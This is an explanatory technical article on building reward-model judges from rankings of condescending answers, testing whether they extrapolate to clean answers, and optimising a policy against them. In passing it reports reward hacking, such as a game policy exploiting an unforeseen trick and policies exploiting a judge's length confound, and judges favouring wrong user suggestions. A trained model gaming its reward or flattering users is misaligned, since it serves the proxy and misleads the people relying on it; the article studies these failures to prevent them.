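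The alternative is to label some answers individually. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to preference pairs. Its judge spreads probability over the scores 1 to 9, and training moves the probability for bad answers into 1–3, normal answers into 4–6 and good answers into 7–9. All four payslip answers would have to fit into 1–3, in their ranked order, leaving the higher scores for cleaner answers. In a test on 100 excellent and 100 poor answers chosen by experts, the labels moved the scores toward the intended ends of the scale. The 32-billion-parameter judge's overall score on ranking benchmarks hardly changed (73.9 with the labels, 74.2 without), so the main benefit is the fixed scale.

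Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, asked how few labels are enough. Their judge predicts an answer's score and how widely opinions about it vary. They prove that two yes/no labels per answer, one for passing a low threshold and one for passing a high threshold, determine both numbers. For example, the low threshold, "tolerable", could be set at 0 and the high one, "clean", at 1. If 16% of raters would then call the payslip answer with 2 remarks tolerable and 2.3% would call it clean, its score is −1 and the spread of opinion is 1. Not every answer needs these labels, since the judges still beat nearly all the alternatives with half the labels removed.

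Fang and colleagues set their thresholds at fixed percentiles of another model's scores, but the thresholds here need a different source. If every answer in the data is condescending, the top percentiles contain only the least condescending ones, and the judge would learn to rate them as good. Setting the thresholds with a written rule, such as "no remark implies that the reader is slow", avoids this. Some of Fang and colleagues' gain in accuracy may also have come from information in the other model's scores rather than from the thresholds.

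### Other ways to build a judge

A yes/no classifier that predicts whether an answer is acceptable would solve the threshold problem directly, but it can't learn anything from the payslip ranking because all four labels would be "no". A developer could instead mark the winner of each comparison "yes" and the loser "no". The answer with 3 remarks would then get two "yes" labels and one "no", so its label would depend on which answer it is compared with.

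Sun and colleagues argue that ordinary classifiers can learn from comparisons because a judge only has to put answers in the right order. After more than 12,000 training runs, they report that classifiers work well. The right order is enough for picking the best of several sampled answers. For reinforcement learning, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, also require larger differences in quality to produce larger differences in reward, because the differences in reward determine how strongly the policy changes.

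Regression trains the judge to predict a rating that people gave to each answer separately. The output is easy to interpret, so a developer can set a threshold, but ratings can miss small differences. In the data of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Someone rating condescension on a five-point scale might well give the same rating to an answer with two condescending remarks and one with three.

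*HelpSteer2-Preference* gives an unusually fair comparison of these designs, because the same prompts and answers had both ratings and preferences. All the judges started from one 70-billion-parameter model. The benchmark, RewardBench, measures how often a judge prefers the better of two answers:

| Judge | Overall | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
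| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Written justification, then a choice | 88.1 | 90.9 |

The best regression and Bradley–Terry judges score almost the same, and combining them helps slightly. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the similarity by showing that lower error on ratings also limits error on comparisons. Differences of a point or two shouldn't decide the choice between them, especially since *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of contamination. RewardBench's safety questions also test whether a judge scores refusing or complying higher, which has little to do with tone.

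Reasoning can still help a judge, despite the poor result for written justifications. The judge in that result had imitated annotators' explanations, and it did better, at 90.0, when trained to output only the choice. Mahan and colleagues instead let an 8-billion-parameter judge write its own reasoning and trained it to favour reasoning that led to the right choice. On data like its training data, it matched Bradley–Terry, at around 73–74%. On RewardBench, which was new to it, it reached 81.9%, against 78.9% for the best judge without reasoning. The gap was wider on safety questions, at 91.0% against 81.8% for a conventional pairwise judge. Judges that imitated GPT-4's reasoning did worse, so it seems to matter whose reasoning the judge learns from.

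These gains require extra computation, because the reported scores come from a majority vote over 32 written judgements per comparison. *Think Twice* (2025) finds that reasoning judges outperform score-only judges above about 14 billion parameters, but a reasoning judge with 7 billion did worse than even the weaker score-only judges.

*RRC*, from August 2026, is the newest direct comparison of score-only and reasoning judges. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained one of each on the same preferences, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter model. The reasoning judge was clearly better at choosing between two answers, but most of its advantage disappeared when its output served as the reward for training a policy. The reward was the probability that the judge assigned to its verdict. That probability is close to 1 after the judge writes out its reasoning, so narrow and decisive wins receive almost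 the same reward.

To fix this, *RRC* has the judge compare the policy's answers with each other, or with a few fixed reference answers, and rewards each answer by its number of wins. The four payslip answers would get 3, 2, 1 and 0. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended chat, this raised the trained policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3%. Like a ranking, however, a count of wins among bad answers has no zero point to mark an answer as free of the bad style, so the least condescending payslip answer still gets the full 3 points. Reference answers avoid this problem only if some of them are free of the style. *RRC* draws its references from a model, and a model with an ingrained bad habit might not produce any that are.

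For a single style, a score-only judge trained with some absolute labels seems like the sensible default, because it needs little compute to score the many answers that reinforcement learning requires. A larger judge that reasons before scoring may be worth the extra compute when the prompts range well beyond the training data.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

A judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. A calibrated judge should agree with the rater on about 73% of pairs with a score gap of 1. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against score gap for their judges. The judge trained only on helpfulness data followed the predicted curve closely, and the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

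The same judges were less accurate when both answers had high scores. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because good answers are harder to tell apart, rarer in the training data and closer together in score. All three reasons would apply to a judge of condescension as the policy improves. The probabilities are most reliable for pairs like those that people labelled. In the payslip example, each answer in those pairs contains at least 2 remarks.

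Calibration also depends on how developers handle disagreement among raters. If three out of five raters prefer one answer, the developer can record a win for that answer or keep the 60%. With the 60%, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by 0.41. With a recorded win, the loss keeps pushing the scores apart, as if the raters had been unanimous. Fang and colleagues compared the two methods on a dataset with many split votes. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. On a separate benchmark of human preferences, keeping the proportions gave 0.236 and recording majority wins gave 0.295. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25. On another benchmark, the majority labels did slightly better.

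Fang and colleagues also point out that keeping the proportions has a limit in a Bradley–Terry judge, which can represent disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. The judge therefore can't distinguish two answers that everyone finds equally patronising from two that divide the raters evenly. A developer may want to treat the divided pair differently, for instance by checking whether the guidelines cover it.

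### When raters picked the worse answer

Everything so far assumes that the chosen answer is the better one. When raters pick the worse one, as in the harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues, the labels must be swapped before training.

The training loss does not reveal whether the labels are reversed. A judge trained on reversed payslip labels can score the answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, so that more remarks earn a higher score, and reach the same mean loss of 0.207 as one trained on correct labels. A policy optimised against it would learn to be more condescending. Data that mixes reversed and ordinary labels is harder to diagnose, because the judge may score helpfulness correctly but harm in reverse.

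Swapping is enough for pairs, since the answer that a rater didn't pick as worse must be the better one. With larger sets, picking the worst of four answers doesn't reveal the order of the other three. The developer can use the three pairs in which the worst answer loses, or model the choice directly by making each answer's probability of being picked as worst proportional to e^(−r).

A developer can catch reversed labels by having the judge score a few pairs whose order is obvious, such as a sneering answer to a question about a payslip and the same answer with the sneers removed. If the judge gives the sneering version the higher score nearly every time, the labels are probably reversed.

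## Checking whether the judge can rate answers cleaner than its training data

The method assumes that the feature that orders the bad answers also orders better ones. The payslip ranking can't confirm this, because even its cleanest answer contains 2 remarks.

### Two judges that agree on every ranked answer

Suppose a developer trains two judges on the payslip ranking. Judge A subtracts one point for each condescending remark. Judge B subtracts half a point for each remark and a hundredth of a point for each word:

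A = −remarks

B = −0.5 × remarks − 0.01 × words

| Answer | Remarks | Words | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 250 | −5 | −5 |
| Second | 4 | 200 | −4 | −4 |
| Third | 3 | 150 | −3 | −3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 100 | −2 | −2 |
| New and clean | 0 | 250 | 0 | −2.5 |

The judges have the same loss, accuracy and calibration on the ranked answers, but they rate the clean one differently. Judge A gives it a chance of σ(0 + 2) = 88% of beating the fourth answer, and Judge B gives it σ(−2.5 + 2) = 38%. Judge B would score a clean answer above the fourth only if the clean answer had fewer than 200 words, so a policy trained against Judge B might become polite but too brief to be useful.

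Many other judges fit the ranking equally well. One of them adds a point for each condescending remark and subtracts 0.04 for each word. It rewards condescension, but it still scores the first answer at 5 − 10 = −5 and the fourth at 2 − 4 = −2, just like the others.

A judge can also fail without any confound. For example, it might give −2 to every answer with two remarks or fewer. This judge would fit the ranking perfectly, but a policy that had reached two remarks would get no extra reward for removing them.

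### Outperforming the examples in video games

The best-known evidence that a judge can extrapolate from bad examples comes from games and simulated robots. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method for training a program to outperform the demonstrations it learns from. Earlier methods usually looked for a reward under which the demonstrations were nearly the best possible, so the trained program learned their mistakes too. T-REX instead looks for a reward that scores higher-ranked demonstrations above lower-ranked ones.

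They tested it on eight Atari games:

1. They saved a game-playing program at 12 points early in its training and recorded one game from each. They ranked the 12 recordings by their true scores.
2. They trained a neural network to score screen images, using the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of clips from differently ranked recordings. For most games they used 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long.
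3. They trained a new program for 50 million frames to maximise the network's scores.

They also covered the on-screen score and the number of lives, because the network could have learned to base its ratings on those instead of on the play.

| Game | Best example | T-REX | Did the network's scores track true scores beyond the examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Yes |
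| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Yes |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Yes |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Poorly |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Poorly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Poorly |

T-REX beat the best example in seven of the eight games. A program that imitated the same examples did worse than their average in all eight. The T-REX scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best average from three training runs, and a developer who didn't know the true scores couldn't have told which run was best.

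Space Invaders is the closest match to the payslip problem. None of the example games ended with all the aliens destroyed, just as none of the ranked payslip answers is free of condescension. But when Brown and colleagues searched for the screen the network scored highest, they found one with no aliens left.

In Pong, the network learned to rate long games above winning ones. A long game is better than a quick defeat, so length probably predicted the ranking among bad games, much as it does among the payslip answers. The trained program still lost, but by a smaller margin.

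The Q*bert result shows that a good outcome doesn't prove that the judge extrapolated well. The program scored 40 times as much as the best example because it found a repeatable trick that none of the examples contained, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The network's scores were a poor guide to true scores in that game. A developer should therefore test the judge directly, even if the trained policy looks good.

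T-REX scored zero on Hero, a maze game with several goals, such as blowing up walls and rescuing people. It also failed to beat novice human players at Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man, two other games that combine mazes with competing goals.

The robot results were similarly mixed. T-REX used nine bad runs of a one-legged hopping robot, the best of which covered a distance of 3.7, to produce a policy that covered 15.1. A policy trained on the true reward covered 15.9. For a four-legged robot whose best example covered 54.6, T-REX's policy covered only 7.3.

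On the hopping robot, T-REX still worked when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. In another experiment, crowdworkers ranked the Atari recordings, and their majority choices matched the true order for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Trained on these choices, T-REX beat the best example in five of the eight games. Label accuracy alone does not determine whether a judge extrapolates, since T-REX succeeded at Beam Rider with 63% of the pairs correct but failed at Pong with 80% correct.

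How well this carries over to language probably depends on the style. Condescension resembles Space Invaders if a clean answer is just one with fewer condescending remarks. Flattery may be more like Hero. An honest reply to someone with a bad business plan has to criticise the plan without being cruel, and ranked flattering replies may contain no criticism at all, so the judge would have to score something absent from its training data.

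### When the policy is guaranteed to beat its examples

In a follow-up paper, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a condition under which the trained policy must beat the average demonstration:

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

J is the average true score, so the left side is the room for improvement. On the right, ε_Φ is the difference between the trained policy's behaviour and the best policy's, measured in the features the judge uses. ‖ε‖∞ is the judge's largest error, and γ sets how much later rewards count. A judge that gives one score to a whole answer corresponds to γ = 0, so the last term is twice its largest error.

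Suppose Judge A is exactly right about the payslip answers. The best possible score is 0, which is 3.5 above the four ranked answers' average of −3.5. If the optimisation works perfectly, ε_Φ is 0 and the guarantee holds as long as the judge's error never exceeds 1.75. By the same reasoning, the policy is guaranteed to beat the best ranked answer, which scores −2, only if every error is smaller than 1. Judge B is off by 2.5 on the clean 250-word answer, so neither guarantee holds. The policy might still improve, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

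In practice, nobody can verify the condition for a language model, because it limits the judge's largest error over all possible answers. A judge with 95% accuracy on a test set could still badly overrate one strange kind of answer that the policy later learns to produce. Worse training examples leave more room for improvement, which makes the condition easier to meet, but the judge then has to extrapolate further, so its errors will probably be larger.

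Brown and colleagues also show why rankings narrow down the possible rewards so quickly. If a judge's score is a weighted sum of features, each comparison is a constraint that rules out some combinations of weights. If the constraints are chosen randomly, each one halves the remaining combinations, so seven are enough to eliminate 99% of the possibilities.

The payslip ranking gets almost none of this benefit. In all six pairs, the worse answer has exactly 50 more words for each extra remark, so every pair rules out the same combinations of weights, and more pairs with that pattern would add nothing. One pair of equally long answers with different numbers of remarks would rule out the judge that rewards condescension.

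The same paper introduces D-REX, which creates rankings automatically by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a program that imitates the demonstrations. It assumes that more noise means worse play. Features that are equally common at every noise level don't affect the ranking, so the judge can ignore them. A developer could do something similar by asking a model for mildly, clearly and extremely condescending answers of the same length.

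### Judges of language on better answers

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested almost exactly the assumption this method relies on. They trained judges to tell low-quality answers from even worse ones, then checked whether the judges could pick the better of two higher-quality answers. One of these tests, which uses the Alpaca set of general instructions, is in their benchmark of the 15 most challenging changes between training and test data. Some methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on this benchmark, but even they scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 changes. The judges were LLaMA models from 2023, so a current model might well do better.

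Clymer and colleagues also found that high accuracy on unfamiliar data can be misleading. A judge trained on Python programming instructions reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history, but the judges' success came partly from a tendency to favour text with low *perplexity*, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. Many judges failed when the researchers wrote examples where this tendency led to the wrong choice. In one simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks but not to answer in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100.

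A judge of condescension could score well in the same way if the clean answers in its test set are also more predictable. It would then overrate a smoothly written condescending answer.

Bai and colleagues measured how a judge's accuracy changes as the answers it compares improve. They collected helpfulness comparisons for their assistant in three stages, with answers first from their initial model, then from a system that picked the best of several samples, and finally from policies trained by reinforcement learning. One judge agreed with people on 74%, 70% and 67% of the comparisons from these stages. It had trained on data from all three, so the decline doesn't measure how well a judge extrapolates to answers better than those it trained on. A judge trained only on the first stage would presumably do worse on the last.

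Good writing can also fool a judge. In a separate test, Bai and colleagues had their judges compare two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and detailed, but claimed that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The judges strongly preferred the wrong answer. This may be because the researchers had written that answer themselves, while the judges had trained only on text written by models.

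In the same project, the policy's harmlessness scores on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies reached the upper tail, or clean end, of the scores in the training data. The data there showed what to avoid but little about what a good reply looks like. Some earlier policies in the project recommended therapy to people who expressed any displeasure. A policy trained only on condescending answers might similarly go so far to avoid talking down to people that it stops explaining things.

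Encouragingly, the judges gave significantly lower scores to replies marked as harmful in a dataset of conversations with another AI system, even though those replies were probably quite unlike the judges' training data. But recognising harm in unfamiliar text is easier than ranking two nearly harmless replies.

### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how much a judge's errors matter at different levels of quality. Suppose the judge's scores run evenly from 0 to 1 over the answers that the reference model gives. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model multiplies the probability of an answer with score u by a factor proportional to e^(u/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If q(u) is the true quality of the answers that the judge scores at u, the trained policy's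 average quality is:

∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

With β = 0.1, the top tenth of answers carries 63% of the weight in this average and the bottom half less than 1%. So a judge that ranks the worst answers perfectly helps little if it misranks the best ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, a judge that ranks only the top tenth correctly can still train a nearly optimal policy once the policy has moved a moderate distance from the reference model.

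The judge is trained mostly on bad answers, where its accuracy matters least. As the policy's answers become cleaner, the outcome of the optimisation depends more on scores that no rater has checked.

The same study suggests that comparing better answers helps. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and then refine it by working out what separated two answers. They trained a policy on the resulting scores and compared its answers to health questions with those of a stronger model:

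| Answers used to refine the rubric | Share of comparisons the policy won |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% |
| Four pairs of great and varied answers | 34.4% |

GPT-4.1 also picked the winners, so part of the gain may reflect its own biases. But scores on a separate medical benchmark followed the same pattern, apart from a slight drop for the pair of good answers. The results come from rubrics and concern content, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for a trained judge of tone.

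### What recent judges still get wrong

The most useful recent tests change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges this way, including the one that then led a standard benchmark. It used questions with known answers to show when a judge chose badly.

The length test used school maths problems, each with three generated answers: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a wordy version of the correct one averaging 477. A judge that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. An older judge did much better when the correct answer was wordy, but several newer judges sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The newer judges' developers had curated the training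 data to remove the usual preference for long answers, and had apparently overcorrected.

The researchers tested other features in similar ways:

| Feature | Result | Does a simple correction help? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | All five judges biased, in different directions | Yes |
| Hedging, such as "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Yes |
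| Position in a list of options | Deviations of 2–28% across positions | For three judges |
| A wrong suggestion from the user | Judges agreed with it 24–63% of the time | No |
| Similarity to a particular model's writing | Weak correlation with the score on average, 0.2–0.4 for some models | No |

In the test of wrong suggestions, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the judge answered correctly when the user suggested nothing, so it preferred the right answer until the user proposed a wrong one. This matters most to a developer who wants to remove flattery, because a judge that starts from one of these models may already favour agreeing with the user, and a small set of rankings might not fully reverse that.

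The simple correction works inside the judge. Before it gives a score, a judge turns the answer into a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over wordy answers and over concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

The judge computes its score from what is left after the correction for length. The correction hardly changed average accuracy on a general benchmark, which fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the judges picked the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, they chose a correct one 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1% before the correction.

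If the correction removed the length term from Judge B, the score would be −0.5 × remarks. The clean answer would then score 0 and the best ranked answer −1, so the clean one would have a 73% chance of winning. But the developer can't work out the length direction from the four ranked answers, because the longer ones are also more condescending. Removing the difference between long and short answers would also remove the difference in condescension. To find the length direction, the developer needs answers that differ only in length.

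Correcting a judge's reliance on one feature can also make it rely on another, a risk Fein and colleagues raise for the more complex biases. After any correction, it makes sense to repeat the tests for the other features.

A judge may also give different scores to equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best judges agree with the annotated preferences 94% and 84% of the time on two common benchmarks. But benchmarks typically assume that one answer is always better, so they don't test for this problem. Judge B, for example, scores a clean 150-word answer at −1.5 and an equally good 300-word answer at −3, a difference as large as the penalty for three condescending remarks. As the policy improves and most of its answers become clean, differences like this increasingly determine what it learns.

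None of these studies trained a judge solely on answers with a bad style and then tested it on clean ones. The evidence from games shows that such extrapolation is possible, but the language studies give several reasons to expect problems, so developers have to test their own judge.

### How to test a judge before training the policy

A developer can start by holding out the cleanest answers. Suppose the ranked answers contain between 1 and 8 condescending remarks. The developer trains a trial judge only on answers with 5 or more, then measures its accuracy on pairs with 4, 3, 2 and 1. If accuracy stays at around 85% on all of these pairs, it will probably hold for clean answers too. If it drops from 85% to 60%, the final judge may be close to guessing when the answers are clean. Clymer and colleagues similarly propose using changes that can be measured to predict what happens under a similar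 change that can't.

Holding out answers doesn't expose a confound that continues into the held-out answers. If the developer trains on the first three payslip answers and holds out the fourth, Judge A and Judge B both correctly score it one point above the third. They come apart only when the developer edits one feature at a time:

| Test | Change in Judge A's score | Change in Judge B's score |
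|---|---|---|
| Go from the third answer to the held-out fourth | +1 | +1 |
| Remove all 3 remarks from the third answer, keeping 150 words | +3 | +1.5 |
| Lengthen the fourth answer from 100 to 250 words, keeping 2 remarks | 0 | −1.5 |
| Go from the fourth answer to a clean one of 250 words | +2 | −0.5 |

Removing the remarks raises both scores, so that test alone would not reveal Judge B's problem either. The developer also has to change length while keeping condescension the same. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that are easy to count, including paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. For condescension, it also makes sense to vary apologies, hedging and how basic the explanation is, since a judge might score simple explanations as if they were condescending.

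Removing the remarks one at a time helps show where the judge's score stops rising. If the judge tracks the style down to zero remarks, its score should rise with each removal. If it gives −2 to every answer with two remarks or fewer, its score for the third payslip answer would rise after the first removal and then stay the same. The increase for removing the last remark should also be clearly larger than the score differences between equally clean answers. Otherwise the policy may gain more from changing its formatting than from dropping its last condescending remark.

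The edited answers should come mainly from the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on benchmark answers can be misleading when the policy's own answers are substantially different. Testing unfamiliar prompts separately from unfamiliar answers also makes failures easier to diagnose. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) runs one test with the same prompts but answers from another model, and a separate test with different prompts. If a judge of condescension fails only on cooking questions, the developer needs more prompts. If it fails on payslip answers from a different model, it has probably learned something about the first model's writing.

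A developer can compare the judge's accuracy with that of simple rules, such as "choose the shorter answer" or "choose the more predictable answer", on the same test pairs. If the judge gets 80% right and the shorter answer is correct 78% of the time, the judge may have learned little about condescension. The test also needs enough pairs, because with 200, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

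These tests cover only features that the developer thought of. To find others, the developer can sample many answers per prompt and have people read the ones the judge scores highest. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) found that judges made more mistakes as the number of samples grew, because rare wrong answers sometimes received the top score. It attributes this to such answers lying outside the judge's training data. On the payslip prompt, the highest-scoring of 100 answers might be a perfectly clean explanation, or it might be a refusal, an answer in another language or a kind of sarcasm that none of the raters had seen.

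If the judge fails, the most reliable remedy is to add clean answers written by people to its training data, so that it doesn't have to extrapolate as far. These could cover a few hundred varied prompts, and raters can compare them with the policy's least condescending answers. Some should stay out of the training data to test the judge.

These answers introduce a new confound. If every clean answer comes from a person and every condescending one from a model, the judge can learn to recognise human writing instead of condescension. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that training a judge on answers from stronger models may teach it superficial features. It is therefore better to have people edit the policy's own answers and also write some condescending ones, so that authorship doesn't predict the label.

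Clean answers written in advance can't represent every kind of answer a policy might produce, so developers may also need to collect new rankings and retrain the judge during optimisation.

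## Optimising the policy against the judge

Once a judge has passed these tests, the developer can train the policy to write answers that the judge scores highly. Training for the score alone would cause problems even with a perfect judge. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the policy with the highest average score gives the single highest-scoring answer every time. Everyone who asked the payslip question would get the same explanation, word for word. In practice, models trained this way have also become less fluent and more repetitive.

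### The objective and its optimum

The penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents this. For a prompt x, developers look for the policy π that maximises:

average of r(x,y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the judge's score, y is an answer drawn from the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

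The best policy under this objective has a simple formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the score:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves:

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and equals 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof.

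Suppose the reference model gives one of three answers about a payslip, with 3, 2 and 0 condescending remarks, and the judge correctly scores them −3, −2 and 0. At β = 1, the formula multiplies their probabilities by e^(−3), e^(−2) and 1, which gives 0.035, 0.034 and 0.050. These sum to 0.119, so the clean answer's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.050 / 0.119 = 0.42.

| Answer | Score | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
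|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 remarks | −3 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 2 remarks | −2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0 remarks | 0 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Average number of remarks | | 2.60 | 1.45 | 0.26 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.68 | 2.37 |

A policy that always gave the clean answer would have an average score of 0 but a KL divergence of log(1/0.05) = 3.0. At β = 1 its objective would be −3.0, which is worse than the −2.6 of an unchanged policy. If β is too high, the policy still gives the most condescending answers, because removing them would increase the penalty by more than it would improve the score.

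Only the ratio of the score to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Rankings don't determine the scale of the scores, so a β that worked with one judge may be much too weak or too strong with another. To handle this, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) rescaled the judge's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's text. For its style experiments, it also set a target KL divergence in advance, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for cheerfulness, and adjusted β by up to 2% at each update to reach it. The model wrote only 24 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so these targets wouldn't suit a 250-word explanation.

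The optimal policy is only as good as the judge's scores. Suppose the three answers have 150, 100 and 250 words, and the developer uses Judge B from the earlier example, which penalises length as well as remarks. The scores are −3, −2 and −2.5. At β = 0.5, the probability of the answer with two remarks rises to 69%, while that of the clean answer stays at 5%. Lowering β further would make the policy even more likely to give the answer with two remarks. Heavy optimisation against a flawed judge can also make answers worse overall.

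### When the policy never gives a clean answer

The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of 0 stays at 0 however high its score. Very rare answers also remain rare. If the reference model gave the clean answer once in 10,000 times instead of once in 20, the optimal policy would give it 0.1% of the time at β = 1 and 1.5% at β = 0.5.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more general formula for this. If a feature appears in a share p of the reference model's answers, the change in that share contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is close to 0 when the model almost always or almost never shows the feature, so the optimisation has little to amplify.

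Real training is slightly easier than this suggests, because a network can generalise from one part of an answer to another. Suppose an answer has five sentences, and each independently has a 50% chance of containing a condescending remark. Only 3% of answers are clean. If training reduces the chance to 10% per sentence, 59% of answers are clean. A policy that can write clean sentences may therefore learn to write clean answers, even if it has hardly ever produced one.

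Before training, it makes sense to sample the policy on a range of prompts and count the clean answers. If none out of 100 is clean, the true rate is probably below 3%, and the developer should first fine-tune the policy on some clean examples. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) fine-tuned its question-answering model on 1,000 examples before reinforcement learning. For condescension, the clean examples could be the policy's own answers with the condescending remarks edited out, or answers it wrote when instructed to be respectful. The fine-tuned model should then become the reference model, because a penalty for diverging from the old one would pull the policy back toward condescension.

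### Best-of-n

The simplest way to use the judge is *best-of-n*, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If 5% of answers are clean, the chance of at least one clean answer among 16 is 1 − 0.95^16 = 56%. With 64 answers it is 96%. When none of the 16 is clean, the user almost always gets an answer with two remarks.

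Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the judge's scale doesn't matter. Shapira and colleagues show that, if there are no ties, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. With n = 16, the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely, and the highest-scoring answer becomes at most 16 times more likely. This limits the harm from the judge's mistakes. If the judge badly overrates a strange answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 times, users will see it at most 16 times in 10,000.

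Best-of-n requires generating and scoring n answers for every request, so it is most useful for trying out a judge or for a service with few users. A developer can also fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, which moves the extra computation from everyday use to training.

### PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so each request needs only one answer. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is the traditional algorithm for this. In the version that Wu and colleagues describe, training repeats these steps:

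1. The policy answers a batch of prompts.
2. The judge scores each answer, and the algorithm assigns the score to the last token. Each token also incurs its own part of the KL penalty.
3. A separate network, the *value model*, reads the answer up to each token and predicts the reward still to come. Comparing these predictions with the actual rewards gives each token an *advantage*, which is positive if the answer turned out better than expected.
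4. The algorithm makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. It stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far in one round, typically by about 20%.
5. The value model learns from the new rewards.

The value model can help locate the part of an answer that lowers the reward. If the seventh sentence of an answer about a payslip is a sneer, the predicted reward should drop at that sentence, so training penalises that sentence instead of the whole answer. But the value model takes up memory, and its predictions may be wrong.

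PPO only approximates the optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested it with a small model and a known reward, where they could estimate how well the optimal policy would do. After two million training examples, their policy was still clearly worse, though longer training closed most of the gap.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems, does without the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores:

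advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four payslip answers score −3, −3, −2 and 0. The mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a useful explanation is penalised along with the sneer it surrounds. This penalty should mostly average out, since good answers contain similar explanations.

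Dividing by the standard deviation can cause problems late in training. Four clean answers that score −0.03, −0.03, −0.02 and 0 get the same advantages as the four above, although the differences between them are a hundred times smaller and may reflect only length. A developer can leave out the division so that small differences have small effects.

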